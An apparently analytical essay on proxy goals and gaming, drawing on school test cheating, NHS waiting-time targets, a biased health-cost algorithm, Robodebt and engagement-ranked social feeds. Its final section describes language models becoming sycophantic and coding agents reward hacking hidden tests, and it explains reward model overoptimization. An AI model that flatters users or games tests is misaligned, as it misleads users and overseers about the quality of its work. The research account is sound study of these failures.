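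Chicago had a warning in the mid-1980s, when a researcher named Perlman retested 23 schools suspected of cheating and 17 others, and the suspected schools did much worse. Yet Levitt observed in Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* that neither side in the later debate over high-stakes testing had mentioned cheating. Opponents worried instead that teachers would drill pupils for the test or drop other subjects. The district began disciplinary action against some staff after the 2002 retest, six years after it had raised the stakes of the tests.

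Cheating also harms honest teachers. A teacher who takes over a class with inflated scores may lose her job when the results return to normal, because she appears to have made the pupils worse (Thomas 2019, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*).

Such policies could increase both learning and cheating, so evidence of cheating doesn't settle whether the 1996 reforms were a mistake. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies suggesting that such policies may raise achievement, and they point out that ordinary test security could prevent most cheating of this kind at low cost.

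### Waiting times in England

The English National Health Service (NHS) is a better case for weighing gains against gaming, because there is evidence of both. From 2001 the government published a yearly star rating for each NHS organisation. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets. A few "key targets" mattered most, and several of these concerned waiting times. Managers whose organisations did badly faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror".

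Reported performance improved a great deal:

- In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By spring 2004 the figure was 5.3 percent, although more people were using them.
- Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. After the target began to count towards star ratings, the worst service reached nearly 70 percent.
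- By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital admission, according to the official figures. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the shares were 10, 16 and 22 percent of patients on the waiting list.

The comparison between countries is valuable because the other three had similar health services but no star ratings. The ambulance figures are also informative because the same target had existed for years, but performance jumped only when managers had more to lose.

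The extra pressure also led to gaming, which Bevan and Hood describe as "hitting the target and missing the point". One way to detect it is to plot the number of calls against ambulance response time. When times are recorded accurately, the number of calls falls unevenly from one minute to the next, with no spike at eight minutes. Some services had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it, which strongly implied that staff had reclassified slower responses. The Commission for Health Improvement found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance services.

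Hospitals found other ways to meet their targets. Some drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring waiting times. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours, which could stop the ambulances from reaching other emergencies. To meet a limit on how long patients could wait for a bed, one hospital put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

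The most serious documented harm occurred at a major hospital that met its target for new eye patients without falsifying records. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. This closely matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which an optimizer takes resources from whatever the proxy leaves out.

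Nobody knows how common gaming was. Much of the data came from the organisations that the government was rating, and no one audited it systematically, a gap that Bevan and Hood call the "audit hole". They put the share of organisations that gamed their targets at between 7 and 33 percent in the studies available, but those studies covered different targets and kinds of organisation. An official who saw that a hospital had met its targets could not tell whether care was good overall, whether unmeasured care had suffered, or whether someone had altered the figures.

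Patient surveys provide an independent check on some of the hospitals' figures. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said so. Patients may misremember, but a 19-point difference is large. The survey figure had risen from 69 percent two years earlier, so some of the reported improvement was probably real, even if the official figures were too high.

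Bevan later defended the system in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), arguing that they had not and that they had brought real improvements in care. An LSE account of his research quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who had no doubt that "targets and terror" worked by focusing managers' efforts on waiting times. Bevan had some involvement in the system himself. According to *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a REF case study on the impact of his research, he was on secondment to the Commission for Health Improvement from 2000 to 2003, when it was inspecting hospitals and publishing ratings.

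The defence is strongest for waiting times, where England did much better than its neighbours and patients' own reports partly agree with the official trend. It is weaker for care as a whole. Bevan and Hood cite a study by Rowan and colleagues that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult critical care. Patients therefore could not use the stars to find good critical care, though the study does not show that targets made that care worse.

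Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets, since the alternatives also have problems. They proposed independent audits of the data, more face-to-face inspection, and some randomness in what inspectors check and when. A manager who can't predict the checks has less reason to concentrate on one number.

The time it took to detect gaming varied. Inspectors reported on the ambulance records in 2003, soon after the response target began to count towards the ratings. But the National Audit Office found in 2001 that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, three of them for about three years or more. Five of the nine cases came to light only after outsiders applied pressure. By 2006 the government was about to abolish star ratings, but Bevan and Hood expected the replacement to leave even more room for undetected gaming.

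### Medical costs as a stand-in for need

In the American case, the goal fell short of the values behind it even though nobody cheated. Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

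*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports an audit of one widely used algorithm. Outside researchers can usually see only such a system's output, but Obermeyer and colleagues also had the algorithm's input data and knew what quantity it predicted. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, comparing each patient's risk score with their actual health and medical costs in the same year.

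The hospital automatically selected patients for the program if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

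This happened because the algorithm predicted medical costs, which it did well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, including poverty, transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of doctors. A more accurate prediction of costs would have reproduced the same difference in the ranking.

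To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The algorithms differed only in what they predicted. When the algorithm predicted total cost, 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group was Black. When it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up, the share was 26.7 percent. The highest-risk group chosen by the second algorithm accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the first, so a hospital that cared only about spending would still have a reason to predict cost.

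Obermeyer and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real algorithm has to predict, so 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target.

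Doctors could have narrowed the gap, because the hospital asked them to consider any patient whose score was above the 55th percentile. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses in each band would have given 26.9 percent.

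Human review can also fail because reviewers override an algorithm too often. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, describe child-welfare caseworkers who did this with a risk tool that was more accurate than the previous method. They conclude that an audit should cover the whole chain of decisions, not just the algorithm.

Using cost as a proxy was defensible because one aim of the programs was to save money, and sicker patients usually cost more. The industry also had no obvious reason to suspect a problem. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted costs, a test that this algorithm would pass. Yet researchers had known for at least two decades that US health care spends less on Black patients with the same needs. The audit appeared in October 2019, almost four years after the hospital's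 data ended. The new algorithms were tested on past records, so they show that a correction was possible but not how long hospitals took to make one.

### Averaged income in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme needed no prediction. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the Department of Human Services had designed the scheme to recover supposed benefit overpayments going back to 2010–11. The Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, and it began as a pilot that year.

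People on benefits reported their income, and the amount they could receive depended on it. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person had reported less, the scheme treated the difference as a sign of debt.

A simplified example shows the error. A student earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and nothing in the second half, when she claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $300. She correctly reports no income while on the benefit, so she receives the full amount. Averaging her $13,000 over 26 fortnights gives $500 in each. On that basis she would be entitled to only $500 a fortnight, so the calculation produces a debt of $1,300 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

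The yearly total in this example is exactly right, but it is a mistake to assume that she earned it evenly. Peter Whiteford, a professor who gave expert evidence to the Royal Commission, explained in an article for Austaxpolicy that even earnings were especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Averaging would have worked for people with steady earnings, but Whiteford analysed government data and found that almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable ones, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

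From July 2015 to November 2019, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is about $4,000 per person, and an average of more than 1,700 people a week. Without a rate for checks by staff before 2015, these totals don't show how many more notices automation produced. But automation would increase the number because repeating a calculation on existing records takes very little work, while establishing what someone earned in a particular fortnight may require payslips or a call to an employer.

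The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. In 2017, Whiteford warned about income averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that tribunal members repeatedly ruled against the practice and oversight agencies held several inquiries. But the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began.

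The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It made 57 recommendations, including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred, and published its report, *Operation Myrtleford*, in March 2026, more than six years after the practice ended.

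The scheme probably survived partly because the government and the recipients had different interests. If a recipient paid a debt they did not owe, the government still gained revenue, so the error did not necessarily look like a failure in the budget.

### What automation changed

The four cases come from different countries and services, so they cannot isolate the effect of automation. The two automated systems were also simple by current standards. One was a statistical predictor, and the other did little more than division. They provide evidence about applying a proxy automatically to many people, but do not test whether a more capable system would have a larger gap between its goal and the values behind it.

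Still, the gap arose in different ways. In Chicago, someone had to decide to cheat in each classroom, and most classrooms had no detectable cheating. Cheating was 65 percent less likely in classrooms with pupils from more than one grade, where a cheat would have had to deal with two different tests, which suggests that effort and risk mattered. In both automated systems, officials or developers chose the proxy and the software then applied it to everyone, including people whom an honest clerk might have treated correctly, without thousands of separate decisions to game a target. Cases like these lend some support to the argument that AI removes human friction.

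Automation also made the faults easier to find. Jacob and Levitt had to infer cheating from statistical evidence, and even after the retest they could not tell whether a teacher had changed the answers or supplied them during the test. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the disparity to one choice, predicting cost, then change it and measure the difference. In Robodebt, anyone who knew the formula could work out by hand which recipients it would treat wrongly.

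A fault in one place should also be quicker to fix than the habits of thousands of teachers or managers, but Robodebt shows that such a fault can still persist. The government could have ended the averaging with one decision as soon as the objections arrived. It didn't, and the people who received the notices had no power to make that decision.

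## Audits and field experiments on social media feeds

The hospital algorithm and the Robodebt formula each applied one fixed calculation to existing records. A social media feed keeps recording how people react to its posts, and those reactions influence which posts come next. Feeds are also easier to study in one respect, because researchers can collect two versions of the same person's feed, or randomly assign people to different versions, and see what the ranking changes.

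Studies of feeds measure three separate things: what a ranking amplifies, what users say they want, and whether people's attitudes or wellbeing change. For example, a feed could amplify angry posts that its users enjoy, or annoy users without changing their opinions.

### How engagement ranking works

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, has around 42 million daily users who together write about 400 million posts a day but each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The software removes illegal material, picks candidate posts for each user and ranks them. The company's broad aim is to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements. That aim does not determine which of two posts should come first, so the company needs a number it can calculate for every post.

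Engagement ranking produces this number from predictions. For each post, the software estimates the probability (p) that the user will react in each of several ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight (w) that the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of user reaction to tweets, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). Twitter gave these predictions very different weights. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) cites code that Twitter published in 2023, in which a predicted reply counted up to 27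 times as much as a predicted like.

An invented example shows how much the weights matter.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if both count 1 | Score if a reply counts 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 0.2% | 0.102 | 0.154 |
| A politician's insult | 2% | 1% | 0.030 | 0.290 |

The photo ranks first when the weights are equal, but the heavier weight on replies puts the insult first, even though the predictions are the same. As with the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, accurate predictions do not guarantee a good ranking.

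Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that three mechanisms cause the gap between engagement and what people value. The first is that fast reactions are easier to predict than reflective judgement. Anger and envy come quickly and often, and they vary little from person to person, so a system that learns from behaviour models them better, especially when users face more information than they can think about.

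The second mechanism is a feedback loop between the feed and its users' behaviour. A post with a small early lead moves up the feed, where it gets more reactions and moves up further.

Lerman's third mechanism is that these effects compound across millions of people. She describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants judged songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, and popularity varied widely between groups with identical settings. A song's quality, measured in a control condition, predicted its popularity poorly. Even simple software can produce the second and third mechanisms, since MusicLab did not personalize its list or predict anything.

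Lerman's paper presents a theoretical framework and contains no new experiment. She attributes political polarization and poor mental health among teenagers to the same three mechanisms, a much broader claim than any of the feed experiments tests.

### How very active users tilt the ranking

In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) model the feedback loop mathematically. People hold beliefs about some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and most beliefs are close to the truth. Each person clicks on a news item and may then like or share it. A click adds 1 to the item's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η, where η is a weight the platform chooses. Popular items move up the list, and people are more likely to click on items near the top.

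The model's main results depend on who likes and shares items. In the model, people do so only when an item is close to their own view, and people with extreme views do so more often. Germano and colleagues base this on several studies, including one of more than 10 million American Facebook users. In that study, people with more extreme views accounted for a larger share of the political news that users passed on, but the pattern did not appear for sport or entertainment.

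Suppose a moderate article gets 1,000 clicks and 20 shares, while an extreme one gets 400 clicks and 100 shares. If the ranking counts only clicks, the moderate article leads 1,000 to 400. If each share counts as much as 10 clicks (η = 10), the extreme article leads 1,400 to 1,200. It moves to the top of the list, where moderate readers are also more likely to click it. Nobody's opinion has changed, and neither the platform nor the users set out to promote extreme views.

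In a simulation, Germano and colleagues raised the weight η from 0 to 100. The average distance between what people read and the truth grew from 2.4 to 3.6 on the model's scale, and the distance between what the two political sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also increased, so a platform that profits from engagement has a reason to choose a high η.

The effect on accuracy reverses if everyone is equally likely to like or share. Most shares then come from the many people whose views are close to the truth, so extra weight on sharing moves accurate items up the feed. Germano and colleagues suggest that this may happen with service reviews or film recommendations, so the same ranking rule could work well for restaurants and badly for politics.

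One study examined Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of January 2018, which gave shares and reactions more weight relative to clicks. It used surveys from Italy and the United States. After the update, people who got political information from the internet, and Facebook in particular, became more likely to report extreme positions and more hostile to the other side, relative to people who did not.

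This fits the model, but people chose their own sources of information, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, which may have affected the two groups differently. The update also made feeds more personalized, and personalization alone increases polarization in the model.

### What the ranking amplifies

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking with 806 American users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Because both sets came from the same person at the same time, differences between users cannot explain any difference in ratings between the two sets.

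The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) of the chronological tweets' ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68 percent of the chronological ones. Partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents were each 0.24 SD higher. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, so the result does not depend only on readers' interpretations.

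Milli's team could observe Twitter's algorithm but not change it. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers led by William Brady used this for an experiment around the 2024 US presidential election. They reported it in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a Registered Report, which means that reviewers assessed the plan before the results were known. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the design. The team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks:

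- an engagement-based feed that imitated those of the large platforms
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the reach of people who post very often and of posts likely to be toxic, and favoured posts likely to lead to constructive dialogue

The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it, compared with the chronological feed. Almost a quarter of the posts the researchers analysed contained political language, according to MediaCat's *Study: Taking the megaphone away from social-media loudmouths*. The increases are relative, so if the chronological feed had about the same share, 25 political posts in every 100 there would correspond to about 34 in the engagement-based feed before the election and about 45 after it.

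The two studies have different weaknesses. Milli's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and each person's data covered a single moment. Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement-based feed tested there imitated commercial ones. Since one study examined a real commercial algorithm and the other used random assignment, their agreement is good evidence that engagement ranking amplifies angry political posts.

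Engagement ranking also concentrates attention on fewer accounts. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Milli's data using 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants with similar backgrounds. The chronological feeds contained tweets from about 22,900 accounts, and the engagement-ranked feeds contained tweets from about 11,800. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179.

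Accounts that posted more agitating content gained visibility, as did accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, but this advantage disappeared when Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for posting style, Musk's attention and verification status. They say their study describes what users see rather than strictly testing causes. Still, the result suggests that a ranking can favour one political side without using political affiliation, much as the hospital algorithm disadvantaged Black patients without using race.

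Other evidence points to users' own choices as a source of political sorting. *The cultural ecology of social media* reviews audits of YouTube in which researchers used automated accounts. In one audit with 100,000 accounts, recommendations tended to match a viewer's apparent politics but rarely led to problematic channels. In another, accounts that followed only YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than accounts that copied real people's histories. Efstratiou and colleagues likewise found more political sorting in the chronological Twitter feeds than in the ranked ones. The evidence that algorithms amplify hostility is therefore stronger than the evidence that they trap people among those who agree with them.

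TikTok users have much less control over what they see. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes 323 experiments with automated accounts primed with Democratic or Republican content. Across more than 280,000 recommendations, the two kinds of account saw partisan content in different proportions, and the differences were not symmetrical. But automated accounts have no preferences of their own, so this method cannot show whether a feed serves its users.

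### What users say they want

Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they had rated. Overall, participants slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets to the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 SD. Earlier randomized tests at Twitter had shown that the engagement-ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. The ranking therefore increased engagement, its proxy for what users want, but for political tweets it matched users' stated preferences less well than chronological order did. This supports the claim that such gaps exist, though the difference is modest and does not extend to the feed as a whole.

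Epstein and colleagues used a broader measure, based on a standard list of 19 personal values such as caring, tradition and security. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X and asked about their values. A language model trained on human ratings scored the values that posts expressed. The researchers compared all the posts from accounts a person followed with those that the algorithm was more likely to promote to the "For You" feed.

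They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, at 0.30. The correlation between people's values and what the algorithm amplified was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the misalignment is well supported for Democrats but close to zero for Republicans. Participants believed that the algorithm slightly favoured their values.

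Epstein and colleagues looked for a possible cause in how people reacted to posts over the next 24 hours. The table gives the correlation between people's own values and the values in the posts they reacted to.

| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they also replied to posts they disagreed with. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but that is too broad a summary of these figures because the pattern appears in replies. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of reactions, though the published code weighted them heavily. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they dislike and that the algorithm then shows them more of those posts.

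This explanation is plausible but weakly tested. Epstein and colleagues could score 961 reactions from 149 people. If 6.8 percent of these were replies, there were about 65 replies. They call for a larger study that tests the cause directly.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support to the explanation. He wrote that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" and that the company had known this, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). X had since given predicted replies a 15-fold boost on friends' posts, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The figure comes from a former executive, not an outside audit. If it is right, changing one weight removed much of the problem without a new kind of algorithm.

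### Do clicks reveal what people really want?

A defender of engagement ranking can object that surveys are the wrong standard. People give up nothing by answering a question, and they may claim to want calm and informative posts because it makes them look good. Their time is limited, so how they use it may be better evidence of what they want. Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference, as opposed to the stated preference that a survey records. Twitter users could also switch to a chronological feed at any time.

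Milli and colleagues cannot rule out that participants enjoyed angry political tweets more than they admitted. Participants did report feeling slightly happier after reading engagement-ranked tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

A user's behaviour can reveal several preferences. A person who reposts an article and then argues under an insulting post has revealed two different ones, and the company's weights determine how much each counts. Someone who defends the ranking as what users want must therefore explain why a reply should count for more than a like. A click may also be a mere impulse, a point Edelman and colleagues make about choices in general.

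Germano and colleagues give a different reply, which holds even if every click reflects what the user really wants. When a user shares an extreme article, the ranking also shows it to other people. Its effect on them is an externality, like those that Korinek and Balwit describe, and we can't tell from the first user's enjoyment whether the others wanted to see it.

Ranking by stated preference has its own problems. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side hardly changed.

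Many tweets were tied because participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no". When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets that were not hostile to the other side, instead of at random, hostile tweets became much less common, and people did not see more tweets from their own side. The simulation chose from only about 20 tweets, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might get different results.

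The Bluesky experiment suggests that users lose little enjoyment when a feed gives less reach to toxic posts. After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. This is again survey evidence, but respondents were rating weeks of real use rather than single posts.

### Effects on attitudes

Milli's participants felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08 SD) after reading engagement-ranked tweets. They answered right after each tweet, so the study does not show whether the feelings lasted.

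The best-known evidence against lasting effects comes from Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed in place of the usual one. People with the usual feed spent more time on the platform and saw more from sources that shared their views. Yet switching feeds for up to three months had no significant effect on affective polarization, the dislike people feel for the other party. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or political advertisements, or reduced content from like-minded sources, also found no effect on polarization.

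Given these results, switching one person's feed to chronological order is unlikely to have a large effect within a few months. Critics of engagement ranking have given several reasons the algorithm might still matter.

Milli and colleagues point out that the experiments changed only some users' feeds. If politicians and news outlets write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them, a person with a chronological feed still sees those posts. Only changing everyone's feed would remove this effect. Germano and colleagues think this may explain why they found more polarization after Facebook's 2018 update, which applied to everybody. They also found signs that the effect on extreme views took time to appear. The argument is reasonable, but testing it depends on evidence without random assignment, which makes other causes harder to exclude.

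A second possibility is that turning off an algorithm does not undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions, for example on policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

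People's choices of which accounts to follow could explain this difference. Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so an algorithm gradually changes what a chronological feed contains. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts they found through it. If the same is true of Facebook, the 2020 experiments underestimated the algorithm's total effect. But the opinions that shifted on X were about issues and events, and a shift in those is different from greater dislike of the other party.

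The third reply is that switching to a chronological feed changes too many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues changed only how much hostile political content people saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* explains the method, which did not require X's cooperation. Volunteers installed a browser extension, and a language model checked the political posts in their feeds for hostility, such as support for violence or attacks on opponents. The extension then removed hostile posts for one group and promoted them for another. Participants knew that their feeds would change but not in which direction.

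Seeing less of this content reduced hostility towards the other party. People who saw less of it also spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, so a company that ranks by engagement would have a reason to reject the change. A defender of revealed preference would count the drop in time spent as a loss to users. But users could also have stopped sooner because they had less to be angry about, and usage data are not enough to tell which interpretation is right.

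Piccardi and colleagues provide strong evidence that hostile posts affect attitudes, but they compared different amounts of hostile content, not X's ranking with a neutral one. The conclusion that X's algorithm polarizes people also requires evidence, such as Milli's, that the algorithm increases hostile content. Experiments support both steps, but the size of the effect in ordinary use remains uncertain.

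Over two months in the Bluesky study, people with the engagement-based feed thought that their network was more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

### Effects on wellbeing

The evidence on wellbeing is more limited. Milli and colleagues measured emotions right after each tweet, and the Bluesky team asked about enjoyment of the platform. Neither measure shows whether people's lives get better or worse over months or years.

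Lerman argues that feeds harm adolescents by promoting content that provokes envy, such as idealized pictures of bodies, and by showing them more of it each time they react. She cites evidence that recommendation algorithms on short-video platforms show users at risk of eating disorders more content about extreme dieting. Meta-analyses also find that people who use digital platforms more tend to have poorer mental health. This association does not establish a cause, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online, and Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute the causal effect. A jury in Los Angeles has considered a related question about harm to a young user.

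Even proof that social media use causes harm would not show that ranking was responsible, because time spent on any feed, including a chronological one, could displace sleep or time with friends. Testing the effect of ranking would require assigning people to different feeds for long enough to affect their health, and measuring their sleep, mood and friendships independently of their activity on the platform.

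### Better prediction and the gap

Stanford University claims in its account of the X study that the better the algorithm gets at interpreting users' behaviour, the further it moves from what they care about. This is a version of the amplification claim, but Epstein and colleagues did not test it, because they examined one algorithm and did not compare it with weaker or stronger versions.

The invented scores for the photo and the insult show why the answer depends on the goal. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, a better predictor will be better at finding the posts each person cannot resist answering. If the company instead gives more weight to reactions people stand by, the same improvement will help it find posts they are glad to have seen.

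More capable AI could also make better goals practical. Platforms have relied on clicks partly because users rarely fill in surveys. Language models can now detect whether a post is hostile or identify the values it expresses, as they did in three of these studies. A company could use the results to rank posts, but it would have to accept the loss of engagement that Piccardi and colleagues observed.

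## Controlled experiments with language models

Outside researchers can rarely retrain a company's feed algorithm, but they can download a small language model, train copies of it towards different goals and compare what the copies write. They can also design the task so that they know in advance what a good result would be. Researchers varied different things across the experiments, which determines what each one can show about whether the gap exists and whether more capable AI would widen it.

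| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizing a learned score | Optimization pressure | Existence, and the effect of pressure |
| Competing for a simulated audience | Whether a model trained on the audience's choices | Existence, and the effect of pressure |
| Flattering advice | Whether the adviser flattered the user | Existence |
| Advisers with a hidden objective | The adviser's goal | Existence, and whether users notice a conflict of interest |
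| Coding agents that see a shortcut | What the agents saw of each other's work | Existence |
| Models before and after reinforcement learning | Amount of training | Amplification, with pressure and capability rising together |

### Training on approval and on automatic scores

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to adjust it towards whatever earns a higher score. In conversation, the score usually comes from human approval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, in which developers use people's preferences to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would choose. They then train the language model to produce answers that people prefer.

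This method uses a person's approval as a proxy for a good answer, and the reward model's score as a proxy for that approval. People may approve of bad answers, for example because the answers flatter them. A model that learns to agree with its users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophantic. The reward model may also mispredict what people would approve of.

Software can often check results in mathematics and programming without a human judge. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes this process for coding agents, which are models that read files, edit them and run programs with little supervision. The agent receives a copy of a codebase and a description of a problem, and it earns the reward if its code passes a hidden set of tests. An agent can't pass these tests through flattery, but its code can pass without solving the problem. Raising the score in a way the designers did not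 intend is called reward hacking.

### A learned score that stops tracking its reference

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton gave the classic demonstration of what happens when a model optimizes a reward model too hard. Measuring the effect with real people would have taken a very large number of judgements, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels. Then they optimized answers against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

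They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n sampling, generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy could keep rising while the gold score first rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for reinforcement learning:

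gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the model, calculated as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting model and the trained one. The starting model's score is set to zero, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and its data.

In this formula, α dominates at first, so the gold score rises. The score peaks when its slope, α − β − β log d, reaches zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). It falls back to its starting level when d is about 2.7 times as large. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5, returns to zero when d is 12.2, and is negative after that.

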